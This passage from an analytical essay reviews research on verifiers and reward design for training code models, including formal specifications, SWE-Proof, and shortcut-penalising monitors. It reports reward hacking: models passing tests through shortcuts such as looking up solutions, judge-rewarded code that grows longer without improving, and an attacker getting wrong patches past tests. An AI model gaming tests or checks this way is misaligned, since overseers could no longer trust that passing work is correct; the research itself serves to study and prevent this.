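The model always received the specification, so the experiment leaves open where a correct one would come from. One example in the paper is a function that looks for a value in a list and returns its position, or the length of the list if the value isn't there. The specification has three parts:

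- The result lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If the result is less than the length, the item at that position is the value.
- No earlier item is the value.

Without the third condition, a function could always return the list's length, which means "not found", and the verifier would correctly prove that it meets the specification for every list. A specification can also be wrong rather than weak. If it requires signup dates to be sorted as text, the verifier will certify a program that puts October before September and reject one that sorts them chronologically.

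Specifications can also be long, with a median of 16 lines in DafnyBench but 117 in SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-Proof, the proof covers a separate Python program that models the required behaviour, not the project's own code. The trained system completed every held-out proof. When it also had to write the patch, the share of bugs it fixed, as judged by the project's tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Some of the remaining failures may come from faulty tests, but a proof about the Python model can't guarantee that the patch behaves the same way.

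### Does every fixed reward stop working?

*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the verifier has to improve too. The Qwen team argues that any practical verifier only approximates what the user wants, and that training pushes the model towards cases where the two differ. A stronger model finds more of these cases. The reward can also become useless without any exploitation, because a model that passes every test gets the same reward every time.

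The team's main experiment used the monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the solution. During training, a reviewing agent examined new rollouts, and the team added any recurring shortcut to the monitor's list. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high even as the share of passes without shortcuts dropped sharply late in training. This is good evidence that the tests alone weren't an adequate reward for that model. No run kept the original list throughout, so the results don't show whether the monitor had to keep changing.

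The web page experiments also compare different verifiers, rather than a fixed verifier with a changing one. When a model judged pages from their code and screenshots, training produced longer and longer code that scored well but was no better. A judge that operated the page in a browser prevented this and led to higher test scores. A better verifier design therefore solved what had looked like an inevitable decline in the reward's usefulness.

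Changing a verifier doesn't always improve it. The Qwen team several times revised the instructions for an agent that evaluates large programs written from scratch. The share of cases in which the agent picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added more detailed rules. The team lists training the evaluator and the coding model together as future work. CURE trains a coder and a test writer together, but its trusted tests stay fixed, so it doesn't show that those tests have to change.

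Rajan's attack results fit the Qwen team's claim better, since a stronger attacker got wrong patches past the same tests on far more tasks. But he had told the attacker to avoid a real fix, and models that are trying to solve the task don't necessarily get more wrong patches past the tests as they become stronger. Zhang found no rise in false passes during training with fixed, leaky tests, and in SpecBench the stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out results.

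The two ways a reward can fail also need different remedies. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so training on those tasks can improve it very little, even where the tests are right. It needs harder tasks rather than a new verifier. If a model passes by exploiting a gap, harder tasks with the same gap won't help. To test the claim directly, researchers could train models of different strengths with the same monitor, keeping it fixed in some runs and updating it in others, and score all the models with an independent check.
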